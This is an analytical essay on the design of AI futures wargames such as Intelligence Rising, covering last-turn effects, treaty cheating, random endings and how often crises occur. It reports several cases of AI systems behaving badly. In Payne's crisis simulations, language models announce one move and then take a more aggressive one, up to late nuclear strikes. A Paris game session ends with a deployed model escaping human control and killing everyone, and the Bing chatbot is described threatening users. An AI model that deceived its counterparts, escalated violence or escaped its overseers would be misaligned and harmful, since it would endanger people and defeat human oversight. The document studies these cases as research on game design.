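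An extra turn played after RTAI would cover the missing aftermath more directly. The facilitator could move forward five years and ask each team what its government or company now controls, what it fears and what it would try to change. Players would supply many of the details, so the facilitator wouldn't have to invent a whole society alone. The extra turn would take about half an hour. Organisers could make up that time by starting the game one turn later and narrating the first two years as background.

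## How players behave when they know the end is near

The last-turn effect is a change in players' behaviour caused by knowing or expecting that few turns remain. A team that breaks a treaty in the last turn never faces the others' response, and a team that attacks a rival never has to live in the world the attack creates. An extra turn after RTAI could therefore change how teams behave before it. Players often know the end is near without an announcement. If a group has a room until 5:00, everyone can guess that the half-hour turn starting at 4:15 is the last one before the debrief.

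### Why a known ending undermines cooperation

Suppose the US and China teams have a treaty that limits AI research, and each decides every turn whether to keep it. If both keep it, each earns 3 points for the turn. If both break it, each earns 1. If only one breaks it, that team earns 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game Friedman and Oprea's students played. In any single turn, each team earns more by breaking the treaty, whatever the other does.

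Suppose both teams know the game has exactly five turns. In turn five, nobody can punish a breach afterwards, so both break the treaty. In turn four, both know the treaty will fail in turn five whatever they do, so keeping it earns no later reward, and they break it in turn four too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to turns three, two and one. Each team ends up with 5 points instead of the 15 it would have earned if both had kept the treaty.

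This reasoning has nowhere to start if players never know which turn is the last. Suppose the game continues after each turn with probability p, and each team keeps the treaty until the other breaks it, then never cooperates again. A team that keeps the treaty can expect a total of

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

A team that breaks it now gets 5 points this turn and 1 point in every later turn, for an expected total of

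5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p).

Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating if p is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later turn, so it brings no net gain if the teams can expect at least one more turn on average.

A facilitator could create such an ending by rolling a die after each turn:

| Rolls that end the game | Chance of another turn | Average number of turns | Expected points from keeping the treaty | Expected points from breaking it at once |
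|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 67% | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 to 3 | 50% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 to 4 | 33% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Teams can sustain cooperation if the game ends on a roll of 1 or 2, but not if it ends on any roll from 1 to 4. Even under the first rule, cooperation isn't guaranteed. If each team expects the other to cheat every turn, cheating is the best reply however likely the game is to continue.

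The required probability also rises with the temptation to cheat. If a lone breach is worth 9 points instead of 5, p must be at least 0.75, so a die that ends the game on a 1 or 2 is no longer enough.

### What people do in the laboratory

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared how people played prisoner's dilemmas with fixed and random endings. According to his *Description of data and command files*, the fixed games lasted one, two or four rounds. In the random games, the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives the same average lengths. People cooperated more when the ending was random, so the difference came from knowing when the game would end rather than from its length. A higher chance of another round also reduced opportunistic behaviour, roughly as the theory predicts.

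The theory is better at predicting when cooperation will fail than when it will succeed. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each participant played between 23 and 77 games with random endings. When the payoffs and the chance of another round ruled out cooperation in theory, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. But even experienced people often failed to cooperate when the theory said they could.

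People who know which round is last often cooperate early on, although backward induction predicts defection from the first round whatever the game's payoffs and length. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018), which pools earlier experiments and adds a new one, found that payoffs and length significantly affected how much people cooperated at first. With experience, people tended to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and the first defection came earlier as they played more games.

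The treaty example shows why cheating would start earlier with each game. If both teams keep the treaty for five turns and break it in the sixth and last, each earns 16 points. A team that breaks it in turn five instead earns 18, so next time both have a reason to cheat a turn earlier. But a team may not want to start too early, since the other might always return cooperation. In theory, even a small chance of this can be enough to sustain cooperation until the last few rounds.

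Most groups play an AI futures game only once, so they resemble the beginners in these experiments. Their treaties will probably last for some time and break near the end.

The prediction holds less well when players can react quickly. Friedman and Oprea's games had a fixed length, but pairs mostly cooperated when players could switch moves at any time. A player who defected in the last second gained very little. Bigoni and co-authors (2015) compared fixed and random horizons in nearly continuous play and found that people cooperated more easily when they knew when the game would end, the reverse of Dal Bó's result.

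A random ending therefore doesn't reliably increase cooperation in every kind of game. But AI futures games are much closer to Dal Bó's, because they have a handful of turns and a team that cheats keeps its advantage for at least one of them.

### Language models with a deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has compared crisis games with and without a stated deadline, using language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns.

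In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

Nine games had no deadline except a maximum of 40 turns, which the models knew about. The other 12 games had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario. If neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

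| | No stated deadline | Stated deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 9 | 12 |
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4, wins and losses | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2, wins and losses | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, wins and losses | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2's median highest escalation, out of 1,000 | 175 | 900 |

The wins and losses leave out games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

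GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Its typical peak rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175 on the scale) to between threatening the enemy's major cities (850) and giving a final warning before a strategic strike (950). A side that is about to lose at a deadline has little to lose by taking a large risk. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points in turn 11, close to outright victory, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

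In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes in turn 19 of 20. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. Similarly, when a country keeps a treaty for years and breaks it at the end, its record of compliance makes the breach hard to predict.

Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline, a serious weakness in the comparison that he partly acknowledges. In one deadline scenario, both sides read in their instructions that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, each side learned that its opponent wanted to overthrow its government and that "all options must be considered". The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. The deadline games would probably have had more nuclear escalation even if the number of turns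 had no effect.

The timing also only partly fits the last-turn effect. Half of the 12 deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline. All three cases of strategic nuclear war occurred in deadline games, but two came around turn four or five of a possible 15. GPT-5.2's two cases were partly accidental, because a rule that randomly escalates some nuclear actions had turned a lesser choice into full-scale war. In the third case, Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately.

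Some of the better evidence for a last-turn effect comes from a game without a stated deadline. On turn 40 of 40, Claude announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, but then threatened a strategic strike. However, when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing it was considering nuclear weapons.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to people. Payne argues that simulations with models are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. He cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. The models in Payne's own simulations never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, with or without a deadline. In the experiments that Stuhlmacher and colleagues pooled, by contrast, people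 tended to concede more under time pressure.

The models also differed. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions, so testing only Claude would have shown little effect on escalation. Because one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, the games show more about whether a losing side gambles than about whether treaty partners cheat.

AI players are still useful for finding which rules are worth testing with people. Payne mentions an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which the reasons models gave often concerned how long the game would last. Researchers could run one of the crisis scenarios hundreds of times with models, changing only the deadline, then repeat the most interesting comparison with human groups.

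### The final turn of Intelligence Rising

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising involved people, and their facilitators describe several patterns that look like last-turn effects. Some have simpler explanations.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw several teams reach RTAI on the final turn, but this is weak evidence that players act differently when they know the end is near. A team that develops safe RTAI wins, which ends the game, so RTAI would tend to arrive on the final turn even if players had no idea the end was near. Dice rolls can also produce many of the ties. Suppose the facilitator announces a breakthrough that leaves three teams one step from RTAI, and each team has three researchers and needs one success. Each team then has a 70% chance, and at least two of them reach RTAI in the same turn 79% of the time. Ties would be even more common if teams that knew the end was near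 dropped safety work or products to put all their researchers on the last step.

Broken treaties are better evidence of how players behave near the end. Few games produced an agreement to slow down RTAI or develop it jointly. When one did and the facilitator secretly asked the parties whether they would comply, at least one party with a lot of research capacity usually chose to cheat. The facilitator would tell them how easy cheating was, based on the effort put into verification. Hasty agreements near the end often led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

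It takes only one team to break a treaty, however, so treaties can break often even when each team is unlikely to cheat. If four teams sign a treaty and each has a 16% chance of cheating, there is a 50% chance that at least one will. The secret question also reminds every team that cheating is possible. The late timing of the cheating is more informative. It fits the laboratory results better than it fits pure backward induction, under which teams wouldn't have kept a treaty at all.

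In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. Whether this makes sense could depend heavily on how many turns remain. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of winning 10 points, and the attacker loses 1 point to retaliation in every later turn. The attack gains 2 points on average before retaliation, so it is a mistake with five turns left but worthwhile on the last turn, when no retaliation can follow.

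The facilitators report that military conflict never improved an endgame. It destroyed data centres, teams lost their safety research, and everyone had a reason to deploy quickly in the confusion. If the game stops a few minutes after an attack, the attackers barely experience these consequences.

The race is a better explanation than the last-turn effect for why companies leave safety work until last. An unsafe RTAI makes everyone lose, so a team has a reason to care about safety even in the final turn. During the race, though, capability research helps a company immediately, while safety research helps only at deployment, and a company benefits even if someone else does it. The facilitators saw companies ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it, then hurry to fill the gaps and urge others to help.

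Delaying research is risky because it can fail, and a project that fails in the final turn can't be retried. Suppose a company has six researchers and assigns three to each of two safety projects it needs to complete. If it starts in the final turn, it has a 50% chance of finishing both. If it starts one turn earlier and can retry, the chance rises to 83%. Knowing which turn is last may help, since the company can plan backwards from it.

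No team took the facilitator's offer to delay RTAI for safety reasons. Many of the players already knew about AI safety, so ignorance of the risk is an unlikely explanation.

A team that delays deployment on the final turn never gets to deploy. Suppose its system has a 60% chance of being safe, and one more turn of work would raise this to 80%. If another turn follows, and a rival has probability q of deploying first, waiting gives the team a 0.8 × (1 − q) chance of winning. This is better than deploying now if q is below 25%. If no turn follows, waiting gives the team no chance of winning.

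Players sometimes slowed down when they had time to use the delay. In some games, for example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw teams pause before AGI or CAIS. The last-turn effect would explain why players paused earlier and refused to at the end. But waiting is also easier when RTAI isn't yet within reach, however many turns remain.

### If RTAI really is the last move

The players may have been realistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think RTAI would probably give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, or at least appear to. If that advantage is permanent, the real contest also has a final turn, because a government that keeps a treaty while its rival deploys RTAI would have no later chance to punish the breach.

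This would explain the broken treaties, the attacks and the refusals to delay even if players were not reacting to the end of the session. The facilitators became more worried about war for the same reason. They argue that a runner-up without a guarantee of its autonomy would probably feel justified in attacking.

In the treaty example, RTAI greatly increases the payoff of a lone breach. If that payoff is 41 points instead of 5, cooperation can hold only if the chance of another turn is at least (41 − 3) / (41 − 1) = 95%. Even a game without a planned last turn might not meet that threshold.

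The argument is strong, and it makes it plausible that real leaders would do some of what players do in these games. But real leaders would be less sure which move is the last. They might not know how close a rival is, whether its system will work or whether the advantage will hold. In the game, the facilitator tells a team that it is about to deploy RTAI, and the team wins if the system is safe.

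Real leaders would also have to live with the result. A president whose attack fails still governs a damaged country, and a company that deploys a system with a 60% chance of being safe risks its employees' lives as well as everyone else's. Players risk only losing the game, so even if RTAI is decisive, a game can make reckless moves too attractive.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when the end of the game and the arrival of RTAI come apart:

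| Situation | If the end of the game drives behaviour | If RTAI drives behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RTAI is one step away, and three turns will follow it | Treaties mostly hold | Treaties break and runners-up attack |
| The last turn begins, and RTAI is still far away | Treaties break and runners-up attack | Treaties mostly hold |
| A team can deploy RTAI, and three turns remain | Some teams delay | Teams still refuse |

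Existing records could help with the second situation. In their report forms for 17 of the games, facilitators also rated the presence of 11 themes, including agreements and military action. Someone who hadn't run the games could go through these forms and note, for each attack or breach, how many turns remained and how close RTAI was. Games that ended without RTAI would be the most useful, but very few of them may include a treaty, so this would give hints at best.

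The other two situations require new games in which players know from the start that play will continue after RTAI. The extra turns must also give the losers something to do. If RTAI brings total control, teams without it will treat its arrival as the end, even if more turns are scheduled. Organisers should therefore run two versions, one in which RTAI brings permanent dominance and one in which rivals can catch up within a few turns. If teams attack and refuse to delay only in the first version, the permanence of RTAI's dominance is the better explanation.

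If teams refuse to delay in both versions, neither account fully explains the refusal. Players who have spent four hours building up to RTAI may want to see what happens when someone switches it on. Facilitators could check this by asking each team to write down its reasons before the safety roll, since people may explain the decision differently once they know how it turned out.

### Random and hidden endings

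A random ending has to fit into a booked session. One option is to roll a die after the third turn and each later one, and stop on a 1 or 2. The game would last five turns on average, or two and a half hours if each turn takes half an hour. But 13% of games would need at least eight turns, so organisers would probably set a maximum.

With a maximum of seven turns, everyone who reaches turn seven knows that it's the last. In theory, players could reason back from that turn and stop cooperating as early as turn one. But people who play once are unlikely to reason that far ahead, and the die ends four games in five before turn seven.

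The facilitator could also roll all the dice before the session and keep the result secret. This makes planning easier, but a facilitator who knows that the next turn is the last might hurry the narration or bring in a final crisis. A timekeeper who has no other role in the game could keep the result secret instead.

Hiding a fixed number of turns is simpler than ending the game at random, but less effective, because players can guess the end from the clock. Organisers could book five hours for a game that may end at any point between two and four hours, and use the remaining time for the debrief, though some clients might feel they had paid for a longer game.

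Random endings have other drawbacks. The die may stop a game just before a treaty takes effect, which leaves players with less to discuss. Organisers could make the roll part of the story, with a 1 or 2 meaning that a company nobody plays has built RTAI. But this would give teams a reason to race, as well as changing what they know about the ending.

To find out whether a random ending helps, organisers could copy Dal Bó's design. Half the groups would know they have exactly five turns, and the other half would have three guaranteed turns followed by the die. Both versions last five turns on average. If late treaty breaches were just as common with the die, the known ending would be a poor explanation for them.

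The die only helps if RTAI doesn't end the game. Otherwise, a team one step away can still tell which move will be its last. Organisers could instead wait until a team deploys RTAI, play one more guaranteed turn, and then start rolling. At the same odds, this adds three turns on average, or an hour and a half, so the game would have to begin closer to RTAI.

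## Whether limited time produces crises

Crises also happen long before the last turn. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), Billy Perrigo describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into play, in the simulated year 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

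A sceptic could blame this stand-off on the schedule, arguing that the organisers have only one afternoon and so need something dramatic to happen every half hour. The facilitator may add events to keep play moving, the rules may let problems build up until they cause a crisis, or the players may steer towards an exciting finish.

### Crises per turn and crises per year

Suppose a game has one crisis per turn, meaning an event that could lead to war or mass harm unless someone responds. With two-year turns, the simulated world has a crisis every two years. With three-month turns, it has four a year. If turns take half an hour, players of both games deal with a crisis every 30 minutes, and they may find the two sessions equally dramatic. In general,

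crises per simulated year = crises per hour of play / simulated years per hour of play.

If the number of crises per hour of play stays the same, fitting more simulated years into an afternoon makes crises rarer per simulated year, which is the opposite of what the sceptic would expect.

Compressing years of simulated time into minutes of play distorts what players experience. Suppose a 30-minute turn covers two years, and players spend 15 minutes on a crisis that lasts two weeks. The crisis takes up half the playing time but only 2% of the simulated time. The other 102 weeks pass in a few sentences of narration, so players may remember a world in almost permanent emergency.

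A designer could instead fix the number of crises per simulated year. If crises occur at random and average one every two years, the chance of a period of t years without any is e^(−t/2). The table compares the two approaches for a game of five turns:

| Turn length | Simulated span | Crises a year if every turn has one | Chance of no crisis at all if the world averages one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
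| 2 years | 10 years | 0.5 | under 1% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1 | 8% |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 2 | 29% |
| 3 months | 15 months | 4 | 54% |

With three-month turns, more than half of all groups would get through the afternoon without a crisis. Few organisers would be happy with that, so facilitators have the most reason to add drama in games with short turns.

The number of years a game simulates also affects how to interpret crises in real sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories in around a third of their most recent games, mainly because of competition over computing power. That is a risk of about 3% a year if each game covered 12 years, but about 18% a year if each covered two.

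The Paris session was among the fastest, going from the stand-off over Taiwan in 2026 to human extinction in 2027. Both events fell within two simulated years, the length of a standard turn in Intelligence Rising, which suggests that the Paris group played with shorter turns.

### Events that the facilitator adds

An inject is an event that the facilitator introduces and no player caused. In Intelligence Rising, independent discoveries by companies nobody plays are injects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they include outside start-ups as "shock events", which have no role in the larger story.

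An inject can change what every player can do. After the second of four rounds in the animal-welfare game in Warsaw, players learned that US companies had developed AGI. Animal advocates had organised a strike by vegan employees of an AI company, and it had worked briefly. Once AGI could replace those employees, the US government ordered the company to fire them.

Injects are often hard to separate from rulings on what players do. In the game with the Singapore Agreement, China's player made threatening moves near Taiwan. The facilitator narrated that American and Chinese ships had sunk each other, and ruled out further AI negotiations for that round. This was a response to the player's threats, but the facilitator could have chosen a different one, such as a diplomatic protest.

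The facilitator also influenced the attack on Alphabet later in that game. China's player had thought only of anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned that other countries would condone military force. The player then used both. Anyone counting crises by cause would probably attribute this one to China's player, although he might not have used military force without the facilitator's remark.

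Designers can also leave military crises out, even when a session covers several years. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* (2017) distinguishes games about escalation from games about geopolitical competition. According to the paper, a game about competition may follow a regional balance of power over several years and actively avoid introducing military conflict.

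Facilitators could tie outside shocks to simulated time by rolling one six-sided die for every three simulated months and introducing a shock for each six. A three-month turn would need one die and a two-year turn would need eight. Both versions would average one shock every 18 simulated months. With three-month turns, about 40% of groups would play five turns without a shock, and the facilitator would have to resist adding one.

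### Rules that let problems pile up

Governments in Intelligence Rising are slow to deal with the concerns that new AI products create, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this nearly always lowers global stability. A small shortfall in government action is enough to produce the fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four in their example. Suppose new products create three concerns per turn and governments resolve two, so the backlog grows by one each turn. Suppose also that every unresolved concern costs half a point of stability per turn:

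| Turn | Unresolved concerns | Stability lost | Stability at end of turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0, and everyone loses |

These numbers are invented, but they lead to the same outcome as the facilitators' example. The two governments have four policy actions per turn between them, and here they use two on concerns. If they used three, stability would stay at 7 throughout. Players who see it fall to 2 could conclude that AI makes the world ungovernable, when the governments were one action per turn short of keeping it at 7.

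A longer session would make this problem worse. The collapse happens in the fifth turn, so a group that stops after four avoids it. The crisis therefore comes from the balance between new concerns and government actions, and unless that balance changes, extra hours give concerns more turns to pile up.

Turn length affects how plausible the decline is. A 5-point fall in stability takes eight years with two-year turns, but only one year with three-month turns. Real societies also adapt. If stability recovered by half a point per year, it would regain 4 points over four two-year turns and end at 6, but it would regain only half a point over four three-month turns and end at 2.5. Designers who shorten turns should therefore recalculate the damage and the recovery per simulated year.

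The collapse in Paris had more to do with neglect of AI safety than with a backlog of concerns. Research breakthroughs had put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and no team had assigned any resources to safety that turn. The facilitator warned the players that an AI-enabled catastrophe was inevitable under these conditions. One team later deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

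TIME points out that the game's rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. The organisers wanted to communicate urgency, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the session, hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". An organiser with this aim has little reason to make crises rarer. But the players made the decisive choices. They could have paid for safety research, and the facilitator had told them what would happen if they didn't.

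Some exercises that might have gone differently aren't public. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, started a scenario-planning process on AGI in 2022. Officials in the White House Situation Room tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves by playing them against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't tell TIME how the exercises ended. Public accounts of AI futures games may therefore overrepresent sessions that their organisers meant partly as warnings.

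### Fast shocks and slow plans in Warsaw

The Warsaw game of September 2025 shows another way a short simulated span can favour crises. The 19 leaders of the animal movement wanted to test whether their strategies would still work during rapid AI progress. The scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

Events soon made the advocates' plans out of date. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat by executive order. Later it tightened chip export controls, and a short-lived agreement to pause AI collapsed. China stockpiled food and prepared for war. As war risk, unemployment and food prices rose, food security arguments outweighed animal welfare arguments. The US government revoked some organisations' nonprofit status, and a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president. By the final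 round, a world war looked likely.

Afterwards, one participant said that normal campaigning strategies had become completely ineffective and hadn't had time to play out. The organisers likewise concluded that speed and adaptability mattered more than long campaigns. This might be true of a world with rapid AI progress, but people would draw the same conclusion from a short game even if it weren't.

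Suppose a public campaign needs two years to change a law, while an executive order takes effect immediately. In a game with four three-month rounds, no campaign can succeed, because the game covers only one year. With four one-year rounds, a campaign that starts in either of the first two rounds can finish before the end of round four. The executive order works in both versions. Players in the one-year game would conclude that campaigning is useless, while players in the four-year game might conclude that it is worth starting a campaign early.

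Most of the shocks in Warsaw came from other players. The teams playing governments and animal agriculture companies pursued their own aims. So the game gives some evidence about how a government that cares about winning an AI race might treat animal advocates, even if the timing is unrealistic.

Some rapid changes also helped the advocates, so compression didn't produce only disasters in this game. Employees of AI companies who cared about animals became extremely rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. Several governments invested in alternative proteins because they feared food shortages.

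The organisers played the AI Futures Project's exercise once unchanged and then twice with an animal-welfare scenario, and they report that all three runs ended with escalation between the US and China. Because the later versions were based on the first, the similar endings are weaker evidence than they would be from independently designed games. The organisers said that next time they would make players devote more of their actions to animals and fewer to the AI race, which suggests that the players themselves were drawn to the race.

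### Players who want a good story

The US player in the Singapore Agreement game is the clearest example of this pull. He kept playing to win so that the game would be fun and competitive. He also wrote that he had gone back and forth between predicting how a real US administration would act and playing an altruist who had infiltrated it.

China's player had considered invading the US "as a fantasy" before the invasion happened in the game. The facilitator called it the most interesting and entertaining game he had run since moving online. Everyone involved had some reason to enjoy the escalation and did not have to live with its consequences.

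The evidence may also overrepresent games that were exciting to play. Players are more likely to write at length about a nuclear war than about four hours of uneventful regulation, and journalists are more likely to report it. Facilitators recalling years of sessions may remember the dramatic ones best. Even if only one game in ten were this violent, such games could easily be the subject of half the detailed public accounts.

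The same game also offers evidence that players were not simply looking for drama. After the ships sank near Taiwan, the players could have gone to war several turns early. Instead, they quickly defused the crisis because they wanted the agreement on AI safety more than a fight, and it could only go ahead in peacetime. The facilitator allowed this.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that races lead to negotiations between the US and China more often when players portray the two countries' leaders realistically. This suggests that less realistic portrayals account for some of the violence. Organisers could check this by describing a crisis from the game to specialists on China or the US who aren't playing, and asking what the real government would probably do. If the specialists expected negotiations where the players attacked, the game would be exaggerating the danger.

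### Restraint in Cold War games

Playing out a conflict at a table does not always lead to escalation, as older games about nuclear rivalry show. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about how nuclear weapons would change war and international politics, and both groups built simulations, known as the Cold War Games, to study the question. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists acted with restraint.

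Both groups worked at the same organisation, in the same period and on the same rivalry. Their opposite results suggest that escalation depends heavily on who designs and plays a game. The results don't show whether the players' training or the rules mattered more, because the groups differed in more than one way. The contrast also doesn't test the effect of session time. A group that can think about a move for a day may find restraint easier than one with 20 minutes.

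In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) made modest claims for RAND's political games. They valued the games for teaching, for testing strategies before they are used in reality, and for finding problems that need more research. None of these uses requires crises to be as frequent in a game as in reality, so a game with far too many crises can still teach people how to handle one. Goldhamer and Speier also listed variations in form and content that any thorough study of the method should test, and designers of AI futures games could test turn length and injects in the same way.

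A later RAND study, *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), looked directly at whether games escalate too much. It used three games about hypothetical European crises, set a few years in the future, to examine how a game's structure affected decisions. It also compared the number and quality of decisions and the escalation of violence with those in real crises. This is the right kind of comparison, but three games are too few to separate the effect of the structure from the effects of the players and the crisis.

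Organisers of the older crisis games also chose a crisis as the starting point, so those games can show whether players calm it down but not how often such a crisis would occur. An AI futures game covers years and appears to show both. Restraint in the older games is therefore evidence that players can handle a crisis without escalating it, but it is little help in judging whether Intelligence Rising has too many crises.

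In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated the value of crisis games in a series of internal RAND papers. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that Schelling defended the technique. Levine thought the issues were still relevant decades later, and RAND published the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

### Whether faster AI brings crises closer together

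Designers can reply that frequent crises are realistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect AI to speed up AI research, making AI's effects on society larger and more frequent. Regulators and the public would then have less time to recover between shocks.

Suppose each fourfold increase in AI capability causes one crisis. Then there is a crisis every two years if capability doubles once a year, and every eight months if it doubles every four months. If a designer shortens turns as AI speeds up, so that capability always grows fourfold per turn, one crisis per turn is the right rate. It would be too many if the designer used three-month turns just to give players more decisions.

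Not all crises would speed up, however. AI progress doesn't bring elections forward, and an invasion fleet still takes time to assemble. Suppose the world has one AI-related crisis and one unrelated crisis every two years. If AI progress becomes three times as fast and AI-related crises speed up with it, they rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a year, but the total only doubles, from one to two a year, because the rate of unrelated crises stays the same.

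Real events give a rough check on the games. TIME describes two that a facilitator might have used as injects. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and tried to persuade a journalist to divorce his wife. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's, at what it said was a far lower cost. The events were 23 months apart, which happens to fit a rate of one per two-year turn.

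Neither event became a crisis in the sense used here. Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. DeepSeek's model strengthened the White House's belief that it should help American companies move faster, and President Trump published an AI policy along those lines six months later, in July. Two-year turns would be too long to represent that response, but short turns would work only if the facilitator let some alarming events pass without disaster.

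Two events that a journalist chose to illustrate an article aren't a complete count, and both happened before 2026. A more recent list would better test the claim that crises are speeding up, but one year's events aren't enough to confirm or reject it. Suppose an observer counts three serious AI incidents in 2026. If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 a year. The count is compatible with anything from one incident every 19 months to one every six weeks. If the observer picked the year because so much had happened in it, this range would be too high.

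The comparison also depends on what counts as a crisis. In a game, everyone learns about a crisis because the facilitator announces it. Companies may discover real incidents late or keep them secret, which makes the count of real crises too low. But a security breach that engineers contain within a week is much less serious than the prospect of war over Taiwan, and counting each as one crisis makes the real world look more like the game than it is.

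A fair comparison would apply the same definition of a crisis to games and real events. For instance, observers could count only events that led a national government to take emergency measures, and record how long each lasted and how it ended. They would need several years of real events and a log from each game with the simulated date of every crisis. If crises were as frequent in games as in reality but ended in catastrophe far more often, designers would need to change how crises develop, and spacing them further apart wouldn't help.
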